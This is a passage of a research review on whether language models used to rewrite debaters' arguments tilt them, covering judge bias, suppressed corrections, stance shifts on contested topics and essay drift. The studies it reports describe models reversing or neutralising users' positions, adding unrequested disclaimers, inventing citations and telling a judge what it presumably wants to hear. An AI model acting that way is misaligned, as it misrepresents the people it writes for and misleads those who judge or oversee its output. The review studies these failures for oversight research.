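Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, expected models to be less faithful to data they disbelieve, but found very little such effect. They gave nine open-weight models short records made of triples. Each triple names a subject, a relation and an object, such as a battle, "date" and a year. The models had to turn each record into a sentence or two, using all of the facts and nothing else.

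The records came from questions about local Czech and Slovak knowledge. The researchers made false versions by replacing names, places or dates with others of the same kind, and fictional versions by inserting invented ones. The models produced over 100,000 outputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers.

Another model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, rated how faithful each output was on a scale from 1 to 5. Among the records that existed in all three versions, the mean was 4.49 for true data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for false data. False data scored 0.049 lower than true data overall, and about 0.02 lower in the largest models.

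The models sometimes replaced false data with information from their training. When a record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. But such cases were too rare to affect the average much.

When Kochelka and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview rate the same outputs, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large. The texts were identical, so the difference can only come from the judges.

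A judge could produce a penalty by itself. Suppose a rewriter restates every record perfectly, true or false, and the judge correctly gives every restatement of a true record a 5. If the judge wrongly gives a 4 to 18 in every 100 restatements of false records, and a 5 to the rest, it will report a penalty of 0.18 for an unbiased rewriter. The judge might make such mistakes because it shares the rewriter's belief about the battle and treats "2013" as an error without checking the record carefully. A judge could also hide a real effect by accepting "1620" as correct when the record has 2013.

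To decide which judge to trust, the researchers scored 648 outputs themselves. They measured each judge's agreement with their scores using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the 108 outputs they hadn't used to tune the judges' instructions, Kimi scored 0.711 and DeepSeek 0.350.

Kimi wasn't neutral either. It scored every kind of output higher than the human annotators did, by 0.35 points for true data and 0.16 for false data. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty for false data in Kimi's scores. The annotated sample deliberately included many poor outputs, so the difference can't be used to correct the penalty for the whole set. Subtracting it would suggest that the models were more faithful to false data than to true data. The safest conclusion is that the actual penalty is too small for this method to distinguish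 from zero.

The reason the judges differ is less clear. When the researchers told DeepSeek which records were false, it raised its scores for them by 0.25, as one would expect if it had been marking them down for being untrue. But its agreement with the human scores got worse, so it may have become too lenient. Neither judge was harsher than the humans on the outputs it called false when asked. The bias may come from the oddness of the sentences rather than from disbelief itself.

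This matters for the summarisation results, which also depend on a judging model. Zahraei and colleagues checked Qwen against five human annotators on 100 summaries, and every time it agreed with the majority on whether the summary was faithful. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. If all the errors fell on documents with rejected claims, which are half of the total, they would add around six points to a gap. That could account for the smallest gaps but not for gaps of 20 or 30 points. An inverted summary is also much easier to recognise than the difference between scores of 4 and 5.

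### Models that leave false claims alone

A third experiment starts from the opposite worry, that models do what they are told when they should object. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 false statements for *Knowing but Not Correcting* and gave each one to eight models in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the statement. In the second, the statement was part of a routine task, with some background, a description of the output and an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments.

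A user might tell a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia and be corrected. The same user might then ask for a 100-word brochure, without commentary, based on notes that repeat the claim. A model that writes the brochure as requested has complied.

The models corrected the statements in 80% to 99% of cases when shown them on their own, so they could clearly identify most of them as false. Chen and colleagues then took the statements that each model had corrected and counted how many it failed to correct when they appeared in a task.

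| Model | Corrected when alone | Of those, let through in a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

These rates probably overstate how often a single request would succeed. Each statement came with up to ten versions of the task, and the median number of attempts before a model complied ranged from one to four.

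A debate rewriter should let the claim through. The experiment shows that a model can confidently disbelieve a claim without interfering with it, and that an ordinary instruction can often prevent interference. It also suggests that differences between models are stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept correcting most of the statements here, and the next version, 4.6, had the largest FaithGap in the summarisation experiment.

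Chen and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-9B's internal activity on 134 false statements that it corrected when they appeared alone but not when they were part of a task. The model processed the false words almost identically in both cases and found them about equally surprising. They conclude that it notices the error either way, and that the task changes how it responds. Surprise is weak evidence that the model noticed an error, but it had corrected these same statements when they appeared alone.

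Both groups could shift the behaviour by altering a model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding a "correction" pattern made Qwen3.5-9B correct 58.2% of the claims it had been letting through. Zahraei and colleagues pushed Gemma-3 27B the other way, using a pattern that contrasted words like "according to" with words like "despite" and "unfortunately", and raised its faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents. A developer with access to a rewriter's internals might be able to reduce tilt this way, though neither result comes from rewriting an argument.

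### Why the results differ

The two measures of faithfulness are closer than they look. On Kimi's scale, a single wrong fact lowers the score by one point and a completely wrong output lowers it by four. A penalty of 0.049 would mean about 5 more unfaithful outputs per 100 on false data if each additional failure lowered the score by one point, and about 1 more if each lowered it by four. So the penalty that Kochelka and colleagues found corresponds to a FaithGap of roughly 1 to 5 points, or roughly 4 to 18 with DeepSeek as the judge. The average gap for plain facts and mathematics is 16.8 points, which still leaves a real difference to explain, at least if Kimi is the better judge.

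Subject matter can explain only part of the difference. The Czech and Slovak records are harmless, and safety topics produced by far the largest gaps in the summaries. But harmless facts and mathematics also produced gaps several times larger than any implied by Kimi's scores.

The task probably matters more. Summarising 264 words in one sentence involves more choices about what to keep and how to phrase it than turning three triples into a sentence. Zahraei and colleagues tested something close to this by asking models to extract the study's conclusion in the document's own language. Across the 18 open-weight checkpoints with results for both tasks, the average gap fell from 15.2 points for summaries to 5.2 for extraction, which is near the top of the range implied by Kimi's scores. For Tulu-3 70B after preference optimisation, it fell from 31.2 to 2.5. Extraction also came with a stricter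 instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the wording. Nor did extraction help every model, since Claude's gap was 45.4 points, the largest in the study.

Weak beliefs are another likely reason. When Kochelka and colleagues asked their models whether each record was true, false or fictional, the models were right 33% to 54% of the time, and guessing would have given 33%. They often had no belief for the false data to contradict, much like the models that summarised subjective claims. But if weak beliefs were the whole explanation, records that a model called false should have scored noticeably worse than those it called true. In the large models they scored 4.92 against 4.94, and in the medium-sized models they scored slightly higher. A forced choice between three labels may be a poor measure of confidence, but the scores are still evidence that disbelief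 has little effect when the task leaves the model little freedom.

The suppressed corrections support that reading, because the models had strong beliefs in those cases and usually complied anyway. Together, the experiments suggest that a large gap requires not only a confident belief but also some freedom in how the model writes and an instruction that the model doesn't treat as a reason to withhold its opinion. No experiment has varied all three factors separately with the same models and claims.

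### From one-sentence summaries to a debater's argument

A debate rewriter's task falls between these two. It has to preserve everything that matters, as the models did with the triples, and choose new wording for a long text, as they did with the summaries. The results with the strict instruction and the small gaps for extraction both suggest that a well-chosen rewriter with a narrow task would have a much smaller gap than the headline 32.3 points.

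The total FaithGap is also a poor measure of bias in a debate, because it combines changes a judge would notice with ones a judge might miss. If a rewriter inverted the case for Mercury, both debaters would seem to be arguing for Venus, and the judge would almost certainly notice. Refusals would be just as obvious. Hedging is harder to detect, but it was less common. With the ordinary instruction, GPT-4o hedged 6.0% of the claims it rejected and 0.4% of those it accepted. For OLMo-3 32B after preference optimisation, the figures were 9.8% and 1.6%.

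Those differences are modest for one claim, but an argument contains many. If a rewriter hedged each claim independently at GPT-4o's rates, it would have a 46% chance of adding at least one hedge to an argument with ten claims that it rejects, compared with 4% for an argument with ten claims that it accepts. Real claims aren't independent, and a debater who is wrong about the answer may still make many statements that the rewriter accepts, so the calculation shows only that a small difference per claim can become large over a whole argument.

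Models may also hedge less when they summarise polished announcements than when they summarise ordinary arguments. On the Reddit posts, the seven models hedged 23% to 34% of their summaries and almost never inverted a claim. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that posts assert their claims less forcefully, so models soften them instead of reversing them. A debater's case probably falls between a post and an official announcement. But the study had no matching posts with claims that the models accept, so we can't tell how much of the hedging was tilt and how much was a habit of writing "the author claims" about anything informal.

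Two features of the scoring would make a debate look fairer than it is. First, the scoring counts a summary with a separate disclaimer as faithful, which is reasonable for a reader who wants to know what a document says. In a debate, though, a note that one side's claim contradicts established evidence would practically tell the reader which side is right. Gemma-3 27B added such notes to 10% of the documents it disagreed with. Second, the scoring ignores missing details as long as the main claim survives. A rewrite that kept "Mercury is the nearest planet" but dropped the explanation about the far side of the Sun could pass as faithful, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a model makes one side's arguments clearer than the other's.

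The documents also contain no real arguments. For example, a study supposedly proved that the Sun orbits the Earth, but the reader learns only that the study was large and rigorous. A debater gives reasons. Good reasons might make the rewriter less sure of its prior and so less likely to interfere, but they also give it more places to interfere. The rewriter may also be given both cases, and these experiments did not test whether seeing the opposing case changes how a model treats either one.

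The results for subjective claims are reassuring for debates in which the rewriter has no firm opinion, but less so for those in which the obvious answer is wrong and the rewriter is likely to be confident in that answer. Even for subjective claims, labelling summaries as faithful or unfaithful is a coarse measure. A summary can report that a study supports nuclear power, and so count as faithful, while its wording makes the support sound a little weaker than in the original.

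## Experiments on rewriting opinions about contested topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues used stance scores to measure changes too subtle to show up in a count of unfaithful summaries. They told language models to rewrite people's texts about contested topics without changing the meaning, then scored the stance of each text before and after.

The models did two tasks. In the first, they improved Twitter posts from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the second, they turned single-sentence arguments from the internet into posts. Those arguments covered abortion and seven new topics, for 13 topics in all.

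Eight of the nine models were open-weight, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Ministral and GPT families, and the ninth was OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.6 Luna. All nine models had a standing instruction to make posts "clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning." The request came in three versions, which for the Twitter posts were to improve the post, to make it more engaging, or to write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, so it rewrote every text fifteen times.

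### How the stance score works

The score compares a text with others whose position is already known:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers instruct it to focus on the text's stance on the topic.
2. They average the lists for all the human texts labelled "in favour", and do the same for those labelled "against".
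3. They measure how similar a new text is to each average.
4. They convert the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1.
5. They do this with five embedding models and average the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

The conversion in the fourth step is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(similarity to "in favour" − similarity to "against") / T))

where T is a constant that they tune on 20 texts from each side. With a T of 0.02, for example, similarities of 0.62 and 0.60 give a score of 0.73. The finished scores put 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments on the correct side.

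The score measures how recognisable a position is, which isn't quite the same as how strong it is. In one post, which scored 0.72, a supporter of Clinton asked Clinton's campaign to stop emailing them but said they were still voting for her. Qwen3-32B's version kept the request and the promise but had a more cheerful tone, and it scored 0.98. It expressed the same opinion more plainly.

For each rewrite, Tsirtsis and colleagues computed the shift, which is the new score minus the old one. They then fitted a regression for each model and topic:

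shift = average shift + effect of the original side + effect of the text + effect of the request + error

The average shift measures tilt, because compressing both sides equally would leave it at zero. The terms for the text and the request prevent fifteen rewrites of one post from counting as fifteen independent pieces of evidence.

The main analysis excludes rewrites that crossed 0.5, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view. An automated debate may have nobody to reject such rewrites, so they matter more there.

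### Which way the edits push

Gemma-3 12B shifted the Twitter posts toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them toward "against". All six 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the average shift with 95% probability under the regression) excluded zero. Results were similar for the other models and the second task, except that the interval included zero for a few combinations of model and topic.

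Tsirtsis and colleagues show the sizes of these shifts only in charts but give exact rates for the crossings. The table shows the average of those rates over the nine models and, separately, the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Topic | Against → in favour, average | In favour → against, average | Against → in favour, Luna | In favour → against, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving Twitter posts** | | | | |
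| Feminism | 40.7% | 1.3% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 36.6% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 11.8% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 8.2% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 2.3% | 10.9% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| **Turning arguments into posts** | | | | |
| Abortion | 26.7% | 2.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |
| Gun control | 24.5% | 1.5% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
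| Marijuana legalisation | 23.4% | 1.6% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Nuclear energy | 16.9% | 1.2% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Minimum wage | 13.0% | 1.7% | 8.2% | 1.2% |
| School uniforms | 8.5% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Cloning | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Death penalty | 1.3% | 17.4% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

On eight of the 13 topics, all nine models turned opposing texts into supporting ones more often than the reverse. On the death penalty, all nine more often turned supporting texts into opposing ones.

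Some of the crossings from one side to the other clearly reverse the original opinion. One post cheered on another user with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder", and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it as a tribute to a strong woman, with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Another post mocked the United Nations for being alarmed that ice cracks in summer, and used a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B treated the sarcasm as literal and produced an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice.

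These posts are short, often sarcastic, and sometimes state their position only in a hashtag, so they are much easier to misread than a case in which a debater spells out a claim and the reasons for it. Rates like 40.7% are therefore a poor predictor of the rates in debates.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. It places only 82% of the human posts about feminism on the correct side, and it might count a rewrite as a crossing when the rewrite removed a post's hostility but kept its opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants to reduce the effect of such errors. The climate figures also seem to come from a tiny sample, because many are exact multiples of 1/390, as they would be with 26 posts on each side and fifteen rewrites of each post.

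### Opinion or enthusiasm

These models may tend to write in an upbeat tone. If so, a shift toward "in favour" would reflect enthusiasm for whatever a post is about much more than the models' opinions. A request to make a post more engaging is likely to encourage that tone. It would also explain why Gemma-3 12B shifted posts about both Clinton and Trump toward support, since few people like both.

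The rewrites that switched sides suggest that enthusiasm is part of the explanation. The models turned criticism into support at nearly the same rate for Clinton (8.2%) and Trump (7.4%). But they turned support into criticism much less often for Clinton (1.5%) than for Trump (5.7%). A preference for Clinton can explain that difference, but enthusiasm for both candidates can't.

One can roughly separate the effects of enthusiasm and political preference. Subtracting the crossings in one direction from those in the other leaves a net movement of 6.6 points in Clinton's favour and 1.7 points in Trump's. If enthusiasm helps both candidates equally, and preference helps Clinton as much as it hurts Trump, then enthusiasm accounts for about 4.2 points and preference for about 2.4. These figures are only a rough guide because the two sets of posts differ in other ways, but they suggest that neither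 effect is negligible.

Enthusiasm is a weaker explanation for the results on other topics. In the second task, all nine models moved towards opposing the death penalty, although the request named it as the topic, as in "Turn this argument about death penalty into a post", and an enthusiastic model should have written in its favour. The models also turned almost a quarter of the arguments against gun control into support for it. Such arguments often defend owning guns, so a model that was enthusiastic about whatever the text praised would have strengthened them.

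When asked to complete a sentence that began "Regarding atheism, I believe that", the models tended to be positive about atheism, yet most of them shifted posts against it, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call surprising. Their examples suggest that this happens because atheists' posts are often about God and Jesus, and the models write warmly about both. Gemma-3 12B turned a post that said Jesus wasn't real into one about how his story continues to inspire people. Ministral turned a complaint that the crucifixion started the Dark Ages into a teaser about "the cornerstone of hope for billions". If these examples are typical, the models' enthusiasm would explain why most of them don't shift posts about atheism towards their own stated opinions.

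Across all combinations of model and Twitter topic, the correlation between stated opinion and average shift was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts (r² = 0.17). Even this estimate is uncertain, because there were only six topics and the models mostly agree with one another. Asking a rewriter for its opinions is a weak way to predict the direction of its edits, and on atheism it would usually give the wrong answer.

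The clearest evidence that opinions can affect editing comes from a test in which researchers added a political preface to Gemma-3 12B's instructions. The preface had six versions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views". The model still had to preserve each post's meaning, but its edits became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump as the preface became more liberal. As the preface became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. The test doesn't show how much of the shift without a preface comes from opinion.

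### Better models, looser instructions

Seven of the nine models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and an operator would probably choose a stronger rewriter. Luna made far fewer changes than most, turning 18.8% of the posts against feminism into support, compared with 60.8% for Gemma-3 12B. But it turned only 0.9% of the posts in favour into opposition, so its reversals still favoured feminism by about twenty to one. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the larger models changed fewer of the posts against feminism than the smaller ones, but the larger Qwen model changed more. More capable models may make fewer changes without making them any more balanced.

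The instructions were probably looser than a debate rewriter's would be. They required the models to preserve the user's meaning, but also to make the post engaging or polished. A stricter instruction nearly eliminated the gap for some models in the summarisation experiments, but Tsirtsis and colleagues didn't test one. On abortion, the only topic in both tasks, the models turned 11.8% of opposing texts into support when they improved an existing post, and 26.7% when they wrote a new post from an argument. The greater freedom in the second task may explain some of this difference, but the two tasks also used different original texts.

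### Editing whole essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, then revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

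The five instructions were to revise the essay generally, make a "minimal" edit, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. "Minimal" is a misleading name, because that prompt was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which is close to what a debate rewriter does.

Abdulhai and colleagues turned all the essays into embeddings and plotted them along the two directions in which they differ most. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. Each of the three models moved the essays further, all in much the same direction, and into a region that contained no human essays.

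A common drift across rewrites strengthens one side and weakens the other if it leads from "against self-driving cars" toward "for", but both sides could keep their positions if it leads from informal to formal writing. The models did change the style. When they rewrote essays at a similar length, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives.

Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the essays also moved toward support for self-driving cars. In one of their examples, a student listed the arguments on both sides before deciding in favour. GPT-5 mini's version kept the benefits but reduced four specific objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. In another, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude, asked only to fix the grammar, changed the reason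 to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready, so the argument no longer makes sense.

A judge who read that sentence would think the debater was confused. This may be worse for the debater than an outright reversal, which the judge would probably recognise as the rewriter's mistake.

These examples show that such changes happen, but not how often or whether they usually favour self-driving cars. At least one sceptical essay kept its position when GPT-5 mini expanded it. The expanded version still called autonomous vehicles "a net danger" and ended by describing their widespread adoption as premature.

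Nor did the edits always help the supporters. One student's essay in favour made some very bold claims, and GPT-5 mini's "minimal" edit toned them down:

| The student's draft | GPT-5 mini's version |
|---|---|
| Traffic incidents "could eventually cease" | The cars "could significantly reduce traffic incidents" |
| Car insurance "may eventually fade" | "Insurance models could also change" |
| Distracted driving is the main cause of fatal incidents | It is "a primary contributor" |
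| The cars cost up to $100,000 each | Estimates "sometimes reach tens of thousands of dollars" |

The first three changes weaken the student's case, and the last weakens an objection to it. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to challenge exaggerations, and the rewriter would be doing that for them, even though an editor might defend all the changes as more accurate, or at least more cautious.

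The expert's comments may have caused some of the larger changes, since they covered content as well as wording. Measured with one embedding model, GPT-5 mini and Gemini moved an essay roughly three times as far when they corrected its grammar with the comments as without them. But the students had the same comments and moved their essays less than the models generally did, so the comments can't fully explain the larger changes.

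The essays moved much less when the models only corrected grammar than when they rewrote the text at a similar length. Measured with another embedding model, and without any comments in either task, grammar correction moved the essays by 0.051 for GPT-5 mini and 0.039 for Gemini, while rewriting moved them by 0.240 and 0.347. An operator who let a rewriter correct only errors would therefore avoid most of the drift, but would also leave the debaters' rhetoric in place.

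### Essays that take no side

In a separate study, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked. Of these, 28 didn't use it or used it only lightly, mostly for information and advice, and the other 27 had it write much of the essay. GPT-4o then classified every essay as for, against or neutral.

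The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people without access. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

The researchers conclude that the heavy users' essays didn't convey their actual opinions. But only access to the model was randomly assigned, and participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been happier to let a model write for them. The questionnaire before the study asked about writing and AI, not about money and happiness, so there is no record of their earlier opinions to compare with the essays. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would have avoided self-selection, but it would also have diluted any effect.

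Still, one participant's exchange with GPT-4o mini suggests how a model could make an essay more neutral. The participant asked how money leads to happiness, which assumes that it does, and the reply began by saying that the relationship is "complex and multifaceted." The heavy users also rated their essays as much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. People who are satisfied with an essay may not notice, or may not mind, that it no longer argues what they would have argued.

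An older experiment found occasional signs of the same effect when a model rewrote people's existing arguments. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained small models to remove abuse, excessive emotion and similar faults from arguments in online discussions. Some evaluators noticed that, in rare cases, the rewrite had reversed or neutralised the writer's position. Sometimes the model had changed a single word, such as "not" to "is". In other cases it had added counterarguments and concluded that different points of view deserved consideration. This was a particular problem with short arguments.

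The evaluators still ranked this model's rewrites first among six alternatives 44.9% of the time, although they gave it only 2.65 out of 5 for preserving meaning. The model that preserved meaning best scored 4.75 and was ranked last 51.6% of the time. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that these are readers' preferences, and the people who wrote the arguments might have disagreed. Readers' preference for thorough changes is unsurprising, since the task was to make offensive arguments acceptable. But a developer who trained a debate rewriter on such preferences could get one whose output reads well but misrepresents the debaters.

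### Who loses from each kind of drift

The experiments point to drifts toward the model's opinion, toward neutrality and toward positivity. All three can occur in the same text, but they hurt different debaters. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a city should allow self-driving taxis on all its streets. Alice says it should, because they would reduce accidents. Bob says it shouldn't, because the company has tested them only in dry weather.

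Drift toward the model's opinion hurts whichever debater holds the opposite view. If the model's opinion favours self-driving taxis, Bob, who opposes them, is hurt just as much whether the question is about allowing the taxis or keeping them off the streets.

Drift toward neutrality hurts the debater who needs to establish something definite. If the rewriter changes Alice's claim that the taxis "would reduce accidents" to "may reduce accidents" and hedges Bob's claims by the same amount, it weakens both cases. But Bob may only need to show that the taxis' safety is uncertain, and Alice's rewritten claim already implies that it is.

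Drift toward positivity weakens Bob's case, because he is the critic and his case consists of things that could go wrong. In many of the debates that matter for AI safety, one side defends an answer and the other looks for flaws in it, as in the training runs where Kenton and colleagues had a critic attack solutions to mathematics problems. A rewriter that softened criticism would make every wrong solution easier to defend, even if it had no opinion about any of them. This still fits the definition of tilt if the rewriter treats supportive language as the normal way to write, but questions about its beliefs wouldn't reveal the tilt.

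Reversing the question could help show whether a rewriter favours self-driving taxis or is merely positive about proposals. If the city already bans the taxis, the question could be whether to keep the ban, which Bob would support and Alice would oppose. A rewriter that favours the taxis would still help Alice, but one that is merely positive about proposals would now help Bob. None of these experiments reversed its questions.

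Which drift dominates probably depends on the kind of text the model is writing. In social media posts, mild support often became emphatic support. In one example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B raised a feminist post's score from 0.70 to 0.97. Rewrites of essays seem to be more balanced, although the evidence is mixed. When models made general revisions to the student essays, they used 37% to 54% more positive words than the drafts, but also 24% to 38% more negative ones. A plain restatement of a debater's case is more like an essay than a post, so hedging and added counterarguments may be a bigger risk than a more positive tone.

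## Experiments on clarity, argument quality and framing

A stance score measures which side a text takes. A rewriter could leave both debaters' scores unchanged and still favour one of them by making that debater's reasoning easier to follow. No study seems to have directly measured whether language models do this when they rewrite arguments.

Uneven clarity would be fairly simple to test. A model would restate some arguments it agrees with and some it disagrees with, and people would read either the originals or the restatements and answer questions about the reasoning. Clarity would be uneven if the restatements improved people's understanding more when the model agreed with the argument. For now, the nearest evidence comes from studies in which models wrote arguments from scratch, or improved people's arguments without anyone checking which ones the models agreed with.

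### Arguing for and against a belief

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models debate better when they believe what they are arguing. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist has to decide whether to keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, leaving 145.

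The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Each debater made three statements of about 200 words. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, every model argued both answers, and the judge read the statements in both orders. o3 won 69% of these debates against GPT-4o, 61% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 80% against Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 won 56% against GPT-4o and 63% against Gemini, and GPT-4o won 56% against Gemini.

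To find out how much belief mattered, Carro and colleagues computed Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. They treated each model as two players, one arguing for its beliefs and one arguing against them. All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their beliefs, though the sizes of the gaps appear only in charts. In the debates where the models took turns, Claude and o3 had nearly the same rating when arguing for their beliefs, but Claude fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

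This advantage may have little to do with how the models argue. The four models seem to have had similar moral priorities. For example, they consistently chose obeying the law over keeping a promise. They therefore often believed the same answer, and perhaps the judge did too. One question was whether to mock a stranger who can't reach the top shelf in a grocery store. The debater who argues against mocking them will probably win, whatever it believes. On average, the judge gave the same answer in 84.5% of a question's debates with simultaneous statements, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part. A cleaner test would compare how well models that disagree on a question argue for the same answer.

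The researchers also had GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, compare arguments that each model had written for and against its own belief. On relevance, clarity and evidence, it more often chose the arguments against the belief. The paper shows the shares only in charts and reports p-values below 0.0001 for all three results, which makes them reliable but not necessarily large. With 145 questions, four models and three arguments a side, there would be 1,740 comparisons, and a share of 55% would be enough to produce such a p-value. GPT-5-chat also picked the less attacking argument of each pair, and 46.4% of its choices were arguments against the model's belief. So the models were slightly more aggressive when they argued against their beliefs.

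Carro and colleagues suggest that people tell more elaborate stories when they lie because lying takes effort, but they aren't sure that this applies to AI. Alternatively, an answer that is hard to defend may need more explanation, whoever defends it.

In either case, models can evidently write clear arguments for answers they reject. But the debaters were trying to win. When the researchers told them that the judge had a personality that conflicted with their beliefs, they often argued for the judge's presumed opinion instead of their own. A debater with a weak case can look for better reasons, add examples and attack the opponent, whereas a rewriter has to work with someone else's reasons, and its instructions give it no reason to compensate for a weak case. A rewriter also has to understand an argument before it can restate it clearly, and it may mistake an unfamiliar step for an error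 or a digression. So although the models wrote better arguments against their beliefs than for them, that difference may not carry over to rewriting at all.

Writing assistants are a closer comparison, because they write what a user asks for and have no opponent to beat. *IssueBench* (2025) asked models, in many wordings, to write positively or negatively about an issue. They usually took the requested side, but sometimes added perspectives the user hadn't asked for. The stronger a model's default position on an issue, the harder it was to get the model to write for the other side.

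### What models change when they improve an argument

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied how models change people's arguments when asked to improve them. They compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures, from word length to persuasiveness. The texts were student essays, including several drafts about self-driving cars, and very short arguments in English and German. They tested six models, left out two whose output was barely legible, and focused on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

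The models shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average and lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%. They rarely added or deleted whole sentences but often merged them. In the essays about self-driving cars, Llama merged sentences 5.5 to 7.8 times per essay and deleted fewer than one. The number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises fell by 4.9 to 8.9 per essay, while the number labelled as claims barely changed. The fall may overstate how many premises were lost, because one merged sentence can keep two premises and the classifier is only 77% accurate.

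Merging sentences may still hurt one debater more than the other. In the debate about the planets, the case for Mercury depends on Venus spending as much time on the far side of the Sun as on the near side. A judge could easily miss this point if the rewriter put it in the middle of a longer sentence. Merging would do less harm to the case for Venus, because most readers already believe its conclusion and don't need to follow every step. A rewriter that merged sentences equally often on both sides could therefore help the side with the familiar answer.

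The rewrites scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence in nearly every combination of model and collection, but models did the scoring. In a blind test, two reviewers read 20 pairs of texts from each collection and preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. They agreed on 66% of the pairs, close to the roughly 67% expected if each had picked the rewrite at random 79% of the time. So the reviewers generally preferred the rewrites, but there is no sign that they agreed on which arguments had improved and which had been weakened.

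A debate rewriter is meant partly to put poor writers on more equal terms with good ones, and it would do so if it helped the roughest texts most. Huber and Niklaus expected the gains to shrink with each successive draft of the student essays. For two of the models, however, the second drafts gained more than the first drafts.

Huber and Niklaus also read some of Llama's rewrites closely. One student had written, without much explanation, that GPS trackers could confuse a self-driving car into driving down stairs. Llama kept the claim and didn't try to make sense of it. A debate rewriter should do the same, though they see it as a missed improvement. More worryingly, when essays cited sources, Llama sometimes invented additional ones. In a debate, that would give false support to whichever side relied on citations, and the judge might have no way to check them.

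Finally, Huber and Niklaus tested whether Llama tends to make texts more positive. For each text, they divided the change in sentiment by the strength of the original sentiment, and counted changes of more than 20% in either direction. Llama made 46% of the texts more negative and 27% more positive. (The paper reports 335 negative shifts, but its percentages fit 355.) The average sentiment fell from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. They conclude that the model moves texts toward a neutral tone.

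This is some evidence that the enthusiasm in rewritten social media posts doesn't extend to essays. But sentiment is a poor guide to which side a text supports, since an essay can oppose self-driving cars by praising human drivers. The researchers also didn't separate the texts by side, or by whether Llama agreed with them, so the rewrites could have favoured one side even though sentiment moved toward neutral on average.

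### When emphasis carries information

An older experiment found a similar softening when models only paraphrased. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked five models to paraphrase 200 short texts written to persuade, such as clickbait, propaganda and appeals for donations. The prompt didn't mention persuasion. According to a scoring model trained on people's judgments, all five models made the language less persuasive on average.

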